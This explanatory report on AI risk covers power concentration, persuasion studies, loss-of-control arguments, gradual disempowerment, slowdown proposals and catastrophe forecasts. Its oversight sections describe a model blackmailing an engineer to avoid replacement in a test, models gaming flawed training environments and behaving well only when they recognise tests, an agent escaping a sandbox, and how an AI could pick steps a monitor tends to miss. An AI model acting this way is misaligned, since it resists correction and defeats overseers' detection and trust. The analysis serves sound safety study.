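Followers also depend partly on the leaders through *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. Reuters reported in November 2026 that one US official saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as the United States cracks down on distillation and restricts chip exports. If a leader stopped releasing its best models, its rivals couldn't distil them.

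Running a model takes chips, so a company with a hundred times as much computing power as its rival can run about a hundred times as many copies of the same model. Open models therefore spread AI's abilities much more evenly than they spread its labour, and a government that wanted to replace its officials with AI would need a lot of labour.

### What the persuasion experiments show

Companies that control AI might also gain influence by changing what their users believe. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal before and after discussing it in text with a person or an AI that argued for it. AI changed opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, although the debaters had three weeks' notice and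 could win cash prizes. In the fourth, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, and a conversation with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

AI's persuasive advantage over human debaters seems to come from how much information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers made it write at human length and speed, it was only as persuasive as debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. Five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

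*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether a company could secretly influence people while they used a chatbot for ordinary purposes. The researchers randomly divided 3,160 American voters into groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's opinion of a universal basic income whenever it could do so without raising suspicion. This moved support by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, though a more sensitive scale showed a small effect. A single openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points.

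The secret persuasion had little effect, partly because the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations and four in ten users never encountered it. Users of this chatbot still rated it as more biased and were less willing to recommend it. A company that pushed harder would risk losing customers, and outsiders could catch it by regularly asking the chatbot the same questions.

A determined company could probably shift opinions more than the researchers did, since they changed only the chatbot's instructions, not its training. But they also picked a subject on which opinions should be easy to change, and they expect smaller effects in a major election. A small effect can still matter in a close election. If 30% of voters used a chatbot that moved 1% of its users from one candidate to the other, the gap between the candidates would change by 0.6 percentage points.

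Together, the experiments suggest that secret mass persuasion is a weak route to power. Open persuasion works much better, and who benefits depends on who can use it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that cheap AI could help small charities compete with richer rivals. AI could also strengthen the companies that supply it, because they decide which positions it will argue for. Neither experiment tested Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

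### How the replies depend on speed

The most common reply is that competition will keep power spread out. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts America's three leading companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones. Open models add to the competition, especially because they are cheap. But how much a lead matters depends on how fast AI improves. The next table shows how much longer the leader's time horizon would be than a follower's.

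| Time for the horizon to double | Four-month lead | Nine-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (the average pace from 2019 to early 2025) | 1.5 times | 2.4 times |
| 3.6 months (November 2026) | 2.2 times | 5.7 times |
| 1 month (a possible intelligence explosion) | 16 times | 512 times |

At the present pace, a four-month lead gives a company a commercial advantage but is hardly enough to overpower a state. During an intelligence explosion, the same lead might be decisive. The table holds the lead constant, but it could grow, because the leader would have the best AI systems doing its research, or shrink if rivals stole the leader's model, as Chinese spies do in *AI 2027*.

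Another reply is that governments can still regulate AI companies. In June 2026, for example, the United States suspended all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to affect society slowly enough for institutions to adapt. The median LEAP expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030.

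Governments would have plenty of time to learn how to regulate superintelligence if it takes until 2040, but probably not if it arrives in 2028. Restricting releases could also make access more exclusive, because only the developer would have the model. A government that depends on AI companies for revenue may not want to restrain them. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues for this reason that governments should pass taxes on AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens.

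Slow progress would make a coup harder but wouldn't prevent the intelligence curse. Drago and Laine expect AI to develop more slowly than in *AI 2027*, leaving several rival powers, and they still expect governments to neglect citizens they no longer need. Although competition between states is good protection against a single world ruler, it could make this neglect worse, because a country that taxed its AI companies heavily to support people without jobs might fall behind one that didn't.

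### The danger of centralising AI

People who worry about terrorists using AI, or about AI escaping human control, often want fewer groups to have the most advanced systems. Open-weight models are a problem for them because users can remove the guardrails. Governments could license a few developers, merge them or take them over. But all of these measures would reduce the number of people a would-be dictator has to win over. Drago and Laine warn that nobody could do anything if the single group in charge turned out to be corrupt or a later transfer of power went wrong.

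Anyone deciding whether to centralise AI therefore has to weigh two risks. Suppose that letting many groups build advanced AI carries a 5% chance of catastrophe, and that a single project would cut this to 2% but add a 4% chance of a lasting dictatorship. The single project would be better only if the dictatorship were less than three quarters as bad as the catastrophe. Nobody knows the real numbers, and they depend heavily on who would run the project.

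Drago and Laine would instead reduce the need for centralisation by making the world harder to attack. The gap between closed and open models could help. If open models stay about six months behind closed ones in hacking, defenders with access to the best closed models have that long to find and repair weaknesses before anyone can download a tool that exploits them. This works only if the leading companies give defenders access and defenders can repair software that fast.

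AI can also be developed in a few places without being controlled by a few people. Davidson and his co-authors want several independent bodies to have access to the most capable systems, so that no single group can use them unopposed. In *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending, committee members can read one another's conversations with the AI, and *AI 2040: Plan A* keeps several AI companies operating in several countries.

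Such checks work only if outsiders can examine models before release. Anthropic allowed METR to do this, but it did so voluntarily and redacted much of the evidence before publication. Voluntary access offers little protection against a company or government that intends to seize power.

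## Whether humans will keep effective oversight of AI

Some forecasters expect that eventually nobody will control AI. In the sudden version of this forecast, AI systems more capable than their overseers pursue goals that nobody intended and resist correction. In the gradual version, which doesn't require any AI to rebel, people hand over one decision after another to AI, usually for good reasons, until the economy, culture and government no longer depend on people or answer to them.

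### The argument for a sudden loss of control

The scenario in which humans suddenly lose oversight of AI rests on three premises: training doesn't reliably determine an AI's goals, most goals give an AI a reason to keep power, and human checks fail against a system more capable than the people checking it.

Developers train a model by rewarding behaviour they can observe. Models could behave the same way in training, and so receive the same rewards, whether their goal is to help people, to get high scores or to do something else once they have the chance. Training can also teach the wrong behaviour directly. If the program that marks a coding exercise accepts a cheat, the model learns to cheat. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for its models and says there is evidence that flawed environments helped cause some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

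The main objection to this premise is that models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, understand what people want, and nearly always do it. That is good evidence of how they will behave in familiar situations. It is weaker evidence of what an AI would do with its first real chance to escape supervision, because that situation would be unfamiliar and tests can't fully reproduce it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the premise about power in a 2012 paper. He argued that a system is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it has more money and computing power and if nobody switches it off or changes its goals. This holds even if the system doesn't hate people or fear death, but it applies only to systems that care about results over a long period. An AI whose only goal is to translate a letter gains nothing by taking over a bank. Companies want AI that can run projects for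 weeks, but a good accountant also works on long projects without trying to take over the firm. Whether AI will behave like the accountant depends on how well training shapes its goals, so this premise is no stronger than the previous one.

As for human checks, a supervisor who can't follow a system's work can't tell whether the system has sabotaged it. The usual reply is that supervisors can use other AI to check the work, and can restrict what a system has access to. A takeover would also require many steps, and catching one of them might be enough. If a monitor notices a share c of suspicious steps, and its chance of noticing each is independent, the chance that n steps all go unnoticed is

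(1 − c)^n

A monitor that detected only 20% of suspicious steps would miss every step of a ten-step plan about 11% of the time, and every step of a thirty-step plan about 0.1% of the time. But an AI that understood the monitor could choose only steps the monitor was likely to miss, in which case a thirty-step plan might be hardly more likely to be detected than a single step. The length of a plan therefore helps detection most while AI knows little about how people are watching it.

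An intelligence explosion would make oversight harder, because AI might improve faster than the methods for overseeing it. According to Mowshowitz, Paul Christiano therefore wants the pause he called for in November to last until alignment and security are much better.

### Misbehaviour and the limits of testing

Researchers have seen models do some of what the argument predicts, though mostly in artificial situations. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report published with the model in May 2025, describes a test set in a fictional company. The model read emails suggesting that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In 84% of runs, it tried to blackmail the engineer. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, so the figure doesn't predict behaviour in ordinary use, but the test shows that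 a model trained to be helpful and harmless can act to protect itself in extreme circumstances.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found early signs of deception and cheating in leading models. Some models can now also tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. This weakens the main method of checking AI before release. If a model misbehaves at a rate m when it thinks a situation is real, but recognises a share q of tests and behaves well in them, testers will measure a rate of

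(1 − q) × m

For example, a model that recognises 90% of tests and misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real will misbehave in only 1% of tests. If its successor recognises 95% of tests, the measured rate will fall by half although the new model is no safer.

There is some direct evidence of this effect. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from later in 2025, reports that the model sometimes said it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that suspicion, misbehaviour increased in some tests. The experiment is also mildly encouraging, because it means researchers can sometimes detect the suspicion inside the model and correct for it.

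Monitoring AI after release has limits too. Autonomous agents give people less time to step in before a mistake does harm, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that existing techniques reduce failures, but not to the level that high-stakes uses require. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. OpenAI noticed this escape, but one case can't show how often companies notice, because nobody outside would hear of an escape that the company had missed.

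None of this is evidence that AI could take over today. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that current systems lack the abilities needed for a full loss of control but are improving in relevant areas. That judgment dates from February, and December's models are considerably more capable. The evidence so far best supports the premise about training and gives some support to the premise about checks. It is least informative about whether AI would seek power outside a contrived test.

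### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and his co-authors, gives two reasons why society serves people as well as it does. People steer institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people's work, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and his co-authors think we underestimate the second reason because no society has ever existed without a need for people's work.

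The process begins in the economy. Companies mostly produce what people want because consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and most consumers get their money by working. If AI does the work, much of that money goes elsewhere. Firms that require human approval for every decision lose business to those that don't. People also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes employers even more dependent on AI.

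People may not notice that they are losing influence if they are also growing richer. Suppose people control 95% of all spending, and AI systems that nobody effectively supervises control 5%. People's spending grows by 3% a year and the AI systems' spending by 15%. After 27 years, each side controls half, and people are more than twice as rich as before. After another 27 years, people control only 5% of spending but are nearly five times as rich as at the start. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative* disempowerment. It becomes *absolute* if AI systems outbid people for land and energy, so that some people can no longer afford necessities even though the economy is booming.

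Culture could change in a similar way. Until now, ideas have spread only through people, so an idea that ruined the communities that adopted it tended to disappear with them. AI can write, recommend and repeat ideas whether or not they are good for anybody. A small example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models now adopt the same personality with little prompting. Sydney spread partly because models can reproduce it easily, though it did little harm and companies have mostly suppressed it.

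The process is complete if governments, like some oil states, no longer need productive citizens. The need for productive citizens has helped turn even autocracies into democracies. South Korea and Taiwan educated their people to get skilled workers, and both became democracies about two generations later. The three changes also reinforce one another, since companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on lobbying and persuading the public.

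*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as an accumulation of smaller disruptions involving many AI systems, with no one defining event. It would therefore be hard to say when the catastrophe began. No single AI has to disobey anyone for this to happen, so making AI follow its developers' intentions would not be enough. Much of the prevention would have to happen outside the laboratory, in how society adopts AI and how people without jobs get what they need.

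### Whether owners and voters would step in

One objection to the gradual forecast is that people would notice and stop it, because owners don't want to lose their companies and voters who lose their jobs tend to punish the government. Kulveit and his co-authors reply that the pressures in one part of society weaken the defences in another. Voters might want the state to protect their jobs, but by then companies that rely on AI would have more money to influence both the state and the voters.

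This reply is convincing about slow changes that leave people better off, such as a slightly larger share of decisions going to AI each year. It is much less convincing about mass unemployment or unaffordable food, which voters would notice long before AI had displaced them from politics. Governments have also limited competition before, for instance by banning child labour even though it was cheap. The forecast is therefore most plausible if people stay prosperous until they have lost most of their influence.

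One objection is that if AI reliably follows its owners' instructions, power will pass to those owners rather than to AI. That is the danger of concentrated control. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that AI's work will become too fast, extensive and complicated for even its owners to supervise. An owner who approves thousands of decisions a day without understanding them has legal control but little real influence.

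*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios also assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. If job losses caused a deep recession or political upheaval, investors might stop paying for new data centres and the process might stall. But a crisis could also speed it up, because firms under pressure to cut costs would have more reason to replace staff with AI.

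### Whether checking AI pays

Narayanan and Kapoor reject both forecasts. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they object to treating AI as an agent that determines its own future. At every stage between the development of a new method and its effects on the economy, someone can refuse. A hospital can decline to buy a system, an insurer can decline to cover it, and a regulator can withdraw its approval.

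They and Kulveit's group disagree most directly about competition. Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to keep AI under control because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. Kulveit and his co-authors expect firms to give up control because supervision is slow. Both could be right at different times. A firm gains from checking a piece of AI's work if

p × L > c

where p is the chance of a serious error, L is what the error would cost the firm, and c is the cost of the check. Suppose a check costs $5 and an error costs $1,000. Checking pays as long as AI gets more than one job in 200 wrong. Once AI errs only once in 1,000 jobs, the firm saves money by dropping the check.

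Skipping the check may be fine if the remaining errors are harmless, but if each one costs customers and neighbours another $9,000, society loses an average of $10 per job because the firm didn't spend $5 on the check. Making the firm pay for all the damage would restore its reason to check. So Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast looks fairly sound for today's unreliable AI, but as AI improves, the forecast will depend more on liability law and less on firms' own interests. Checking also stops working, however much firms spend on it, if people can no longer tell whether the work is right.

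The laboratories are the hardest case for the normal-technology view, because OpenAI's agent escaped before any customer, insurer or regulator had a say.

### Danger without an intelligence explosion

In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2026) writes that almost every discussion of AI safety he comes across is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether slowing down could prevent an intelligence explosion. He increasingly doubts that this is the right discussion to have.

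He had already argued in February that humanity has little control over its destiny. In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (2026), he describes how his pet rabbit accidentally bit his finger while trying to move a towel. A tiger would have killed him. The comparison is about the animal's power, regardless of how quickly it grew up.

Diminishing returns in research are a weak reason to feel safe, because none of the three premises of the argument for sudden loss of control depends on fast progress. AI that takes twenty years to surpass its overseers could still have the wrong goals, and people could still lose control of it suddenly, just as a bank that has weakened for years can fail in a day. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require an intelligence explosion either, and slow progress might even make it harder to notice.

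Slower AI development would improve the chance of avoiding these dangers. Over twenty years, researchers would see many more failures in systems too weak to do lasting damage, and governments could pass laws and find out whether they work. The debate about intelligence explosions therefore still matters, mainly because it concerns how much time there is to prepare.

### Proposals to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI could improve faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools that a deliberate slowdown would require, because no company or country wants to slow down alone. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

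The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so people with the power to slow their own companies were asking for help to do it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he wanted laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

Amodei went further in September, arguing in an essay quoted in TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to work on alignment. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to its systems. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds that the evaluators would come from several organisations, verify the company's safety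 practices and report incidents. The company also began publishing figures on how well people oversee its AI agents and can intervene in their actions.

The calls for a slowdown didn't persuade the American and Chinese governments, the two that matter most. President Trump said that a slowdown would let China catch up, and that "whoever wins AI, wins". China's government dismissed the calls as fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook". Amodei's essay had also said that a Chinese lead in AI would put the world in grave danger, which can't have made China's government more willing to cooperate.

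### OpenAI's limits and Anthropic's reply

In November OpenAI proposed that the companies begin by setting their own limits. On 23 November, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a shared measure of progress. A week later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The companies could relax these limits as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

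Pachocki's measure is *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities the model gave to each of the N words that actually came next, then

loss = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was as unsure, on average, as if it had been choosing between ten equally likely words or pieces of words. Lower perplexity means better predictions. Limiting perplexity has an advantage over limiting computing power because perplexity also reflects better algorithms, as a METR employee notes in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures even though they help competitors see where the company stands.

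Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures in return and agreed that people must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but pointed out that perplexity leaves out the later stage of training, reinforcement learning. In the examples reported by 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

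Kaplan also warned that a company could easily make a model's loss look worse without weakening the model. And if the limit covered only the first stage of training, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to give models goals that people didn't intend. He would therefore also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to avoid monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

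Kaplan's examples are convincing evidence that perplexity isn't enough by itself, but the measures he adds also have weaknesses. The first two depend on tests, and some models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Estimates of how much AI speeds up research are uncertain, as the wide range in METR's assessment of Anthropic shows. Outside evaluators with real access would help with any of these measures, because they could compare a company's reported numbers with its internal records.

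OpenAI hasn't said where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to one that didn't. These omissions matter because obeying the limit could put a company behind its competitors. OpenAI says its pause in September came "at a real competitive cost", and a company that ignored a shared limit would gain the competitive advantage that the others gave up.

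The proposals also suit the sudden danger much better than the gradual one. A limit on new models would give researchers time to improve monitoring, but companies and governments could keep handing decisions to the AI they already have. To prevent gradual disempowerment, a limit would have to be low enough to keep AI from outcompeting people at most kinds of work, which is the ability companies are trying to sell.

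## How likely forecasters think a catastrophe is

Published estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe range from a fraction of 1% to 99.99%. People often compare them under the nickname *p(doom)*, but they cover different outcomes. Some refer to human extinction, some also include humanity permanently losing control of its future, and others refer to a disaster that kills a tenth of the population. The deadlines differ too, and several estimates have none.

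| Respondents | Outcome | Deadline | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,704 AI researchers, 2023 | "Extremely bad" long-run effects, such as extinction, assuming HLMI exists one day | None | 5% | 38% gave at least 10% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 5% | Middle 90% of answers: 0–70% |
| 661 AI researchers, 2023 | The same, because people can't control AI | None | 10% | 51% gave at least 10% |
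| 655 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or such disempowerment | 100 years | 5% | 41% gave at least 10% |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 95% interval for the median: 0.10–0.75% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 3% | 95% interval for the median: 0.49–10% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI-related disaster kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% | – |
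| LEAP experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | The same | 2100 | 10% | – |
| 59 AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% | Middle half of answers: 14–50% |

Grace and colleagues report the researchers' answers and the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the 2022 contest in which most forecasters failed to foresee AI's Olympiad gold medal.

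Each person should give extinction a lower probability than disempowerment or a disaster that kills a tenth of the population, because extinction would also count as disempowerment and, unless it were very slow, as such a disaster. Either of the two broader outcomes could be more likely than the other, since AI could take power permanently without killing anyone, and people could recover from a disaster that killed a billion. Ryan Greenblatt has guessed that an AI takeover would lead to extinction about a quarter of the time. On that guess, a 20% chance of a takeover means a 5% chance of extinction from a takeover.

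### How wording and selection change the answers

In the 2023 survey, each researcher was asked one of the three questions about extinction or disempowerment. The median answer was 10% among those asked about losing control of AI and 5% among those asked the general question. This is illogical, since loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome. Naming a mechanism may have made the outcome easier to imagine. But the effect is smaller than the medians suggest. 51% of those asked about losing control gave at least 10%, compared with 47% of those asked the general question, so a few people choosing 10% instead of 5% were enough to double the median.

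The estimate depends on which average is used. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the median answer to the general question was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high answers. The question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) made respondents divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, and the mean for the worst outcome was only 9%. The most pessimistic respondents probably gave lower answers to this question because they had to leave room for the other outcomes.

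Researchers' median probability for "extremely bad" outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, although the expected date of high-level machine intelligence moved thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023. The mean fell from 14% to 9% between those two rounds. The summary of the December 2024 round includes the word "unsafe", so the concern evidently remains. In 2023, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

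Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientists Thomas Dietterich and Tim van Erven criticize questions about extinction for encouraging alarming answers. AI Impacts replies that people underrate its methods because of misunderstandings. It did at least try several wordings, so outsiders can see how much the wording affects the answers.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers, "Our survey suggests not". This doesn't contradict estimates of the probability of extinction, because a researcher can think extinction is 5% likely and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here.

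Who was surveyed explains much of the safety leaders' 25%. None of the 59 gave less than 5%, whereas at least half of the AI researchers who were asked the general question gave 5% or less. People who think the danger is negligible rarely spend their careers on it, and the survey took place at a gathering whose organisers chose whom to invite. The leaders also understood "disempowerment" in different ways. One put extinction below 10% but thought disempowerment considerably more likely, and another would not have called it disempowerment if people's considered preferences still shaped the future. The leaders may still be right, since some of them may have reached their view by studying the question more closely than anyone else.

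### LEAP's forecasts and the yearly risk

The Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel several questions about AI disasters between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The largest disaster it asked about would kill more than a tenth of the world's population within five years.

A probability by 2100 is easier to compare with other dangers as a yearly rate. If p is the total risk over n years and the rate is constant, the yearly risk is

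h = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n)

With rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2100. Over the 74 years from the start of 2027, that is about 0.14% a year. But the experts also gave figures for 2030 and 2050, and these imply that the rate changes:

| Period | Slow progress: chance by the end | Slow progress: yearly risk | Rapid progress: chance by the end | Rapid progress: yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
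| 2027–2030 | 0.08% | 0.02% | 1% | 0.25% |
| 2031–2050 | 1% | 0.05% | 5% | 0.21% |
| 2051–2100 | 2% | 0.02% | 10% | 0.11% |

At a constant 0.14% a year, the chance by the end of 2030 would be less than 0.6%, compared with the experts' 1%. A government relying on the constant rate would underestimate the near-term risk by over two fifths. A constant rate suits dangers such as asteroids, which don't depend on what people do. The danger from AI depends on when it becomes capable enough to cause a disaster and whether people have learned to control it by then. If they have, the risk could fall close to zero.

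The median expert on the panel estimated a 15% chance that a disaster from any cause would kill a tenth of the population by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, and attributed about two thirds of the total risk to AI. If progress is slow, AI's estimated share of the risk is about 30%. Optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. Some expected smaller accidents to lead to protective rules before a disaster on that scale happened.

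The panel thinks a smaller disaster is more likely than not. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. Both expert groups thought that if such an event happens, there is a 25% chance it will happen by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. The experts' forecasts therefore imply an overall chance of roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

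Superforecasters gave extinction a very low probability in 2022. Judging by their answer to this question, they seem to accept that AI will do serious harm but doubt that the harm would grow into the end of humanity. The question's threshold for harm is also fairly low, though, since a single airliner crash could meet it.

### Estimates from the September 2026 debate

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Other researchers then published their own estimates. The first two estimates below come from Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* and The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.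 Scribner (2026) collected the others, some of which are older, in *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

| Person | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills all humans within ten years | Over 10% |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | Human extinction | At least 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | "Doom" | 10–20% |
| Dario Amodei | A catastrophic outcome | 10–25% |
| Elon Musk | "Doom" | About 20% |
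| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | "Doom" | 99.99% |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | "Doom" | Much less likely than a nuclear holocaust |

Hubinger's 10% is more alarming than it looks beside the other figures because it covers only ten years. That is about 1% a year, four times the highest yearly risk in LEAP's forecasts, and for a much worse outcome. Some warnings had no number. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. Readers could take that to mean 2% or 30%.

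These people are not a representative sample, since journalists have little reason to quote a researcher who thinks the risk is 0.1%. But concern extends beyond the laboratories. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* describes a sizable minority who fear that humans will lose control of AI, with very harmful consequences.

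In November, Sandle (2026) reported that more than half of AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 35% of respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% preferred faster progress. Opinion seems to have shifted, although differences in wording and in who answered could account for some of the change.

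An estimate of 10% comes up often, including from language models. When Kauk put AI Impacts' general question to 241 models, their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models learned from text that includes published estimates, so their answers are not independent evidence. Someone who asks several chatbots will still get the impression that the experts agree.

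### Biological and cyber misuse

Forecasters expect AI to do harm through both deliberate misuse and loss of control. Scribner reproduces results from a survey by MIT and the University of Queensland, in which 272 experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI-related cyberattacks and weapons between 2025 and 2030 at 21% on the current path. LEAP's experts gave their disaster scenario a 1% chance by 2030 even with rapid progress, so "catastrophic" probably meant something far smaller in the MIT survey.

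In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 73% thought that AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses deserved substantial or extreme concern. The best experimental evidence is less alarming. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial from February 2026, 153 novices attempted biology tasks in a real laboratory. AI help did not significantly change how many completed a core set of tasks.

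This is good evidence that the AI of mid-2025 could not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but much weaker evidence about today's models or about people who already have some training. A trial of this size can also miss a real effect. If half the participants had AI and it raised their success rate from 10% to 15%, the result would be statistically significant only about one time in seven. Even a small increase could matter if many people were trying to make a weapon.

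Evidence of cyber harm is easier to find, because criminals already use AI and AI has found thousands of vulnerabilities in common software. LEAP's panellists named cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure as the most likely causes of a major AI accident or attack, ahead of people deliberately using AI as a weapon. They also forecast the cybercrime losses that victims report to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025.

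| Median expert forecast of reported losses | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Rapid AI progress | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

Even the rapid forecast may be too low. It implies that losses will grow 22% a year, but they grew about 27% a year between 2022 and 2025, roughly doubling. At that pace, they would reach about $86 billion in 2031. The experts did give a one-in-four chance of losses of at least $93 billion if progress is rapid. The totals also include crimes that involve no AI, so a correct forecast wouldn't show how much of the damage AI had caused.

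### Whether such probabilities mean anything

Hinton, who put the risk at 10–20%, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". No similar catastrophe has happened before, so forecasters have no past frequency to start from, and nobody could score a forecast of extinction if it came true. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions was almost unrelated to how worried they were about the long term. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that surveys of probabilities hide uncertainty and the variety of researchers' views. Conitzer (2026) writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that there aren't even clear frameworks for thinking about what self-improving AI would probably lead to.

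These are strong reasons not to treat 5% and 10% as different findings. But governments and companies still have to judge how large the risk is, because carrying on as before makes sense only if it is low enough. Suppose a precaution would remove a tenth of the risk that AI causes extinction by 2100. In a world of eight billion people, it would save about three million lives on average if the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is right, and 24 million if the AI experts' 3% is right. Either figure justifies a cheap measure such as compulsory accident reports. A long slowdown might be justified at 3% but not at 0.38%, especially if it delayed medical advances that would also save lives.

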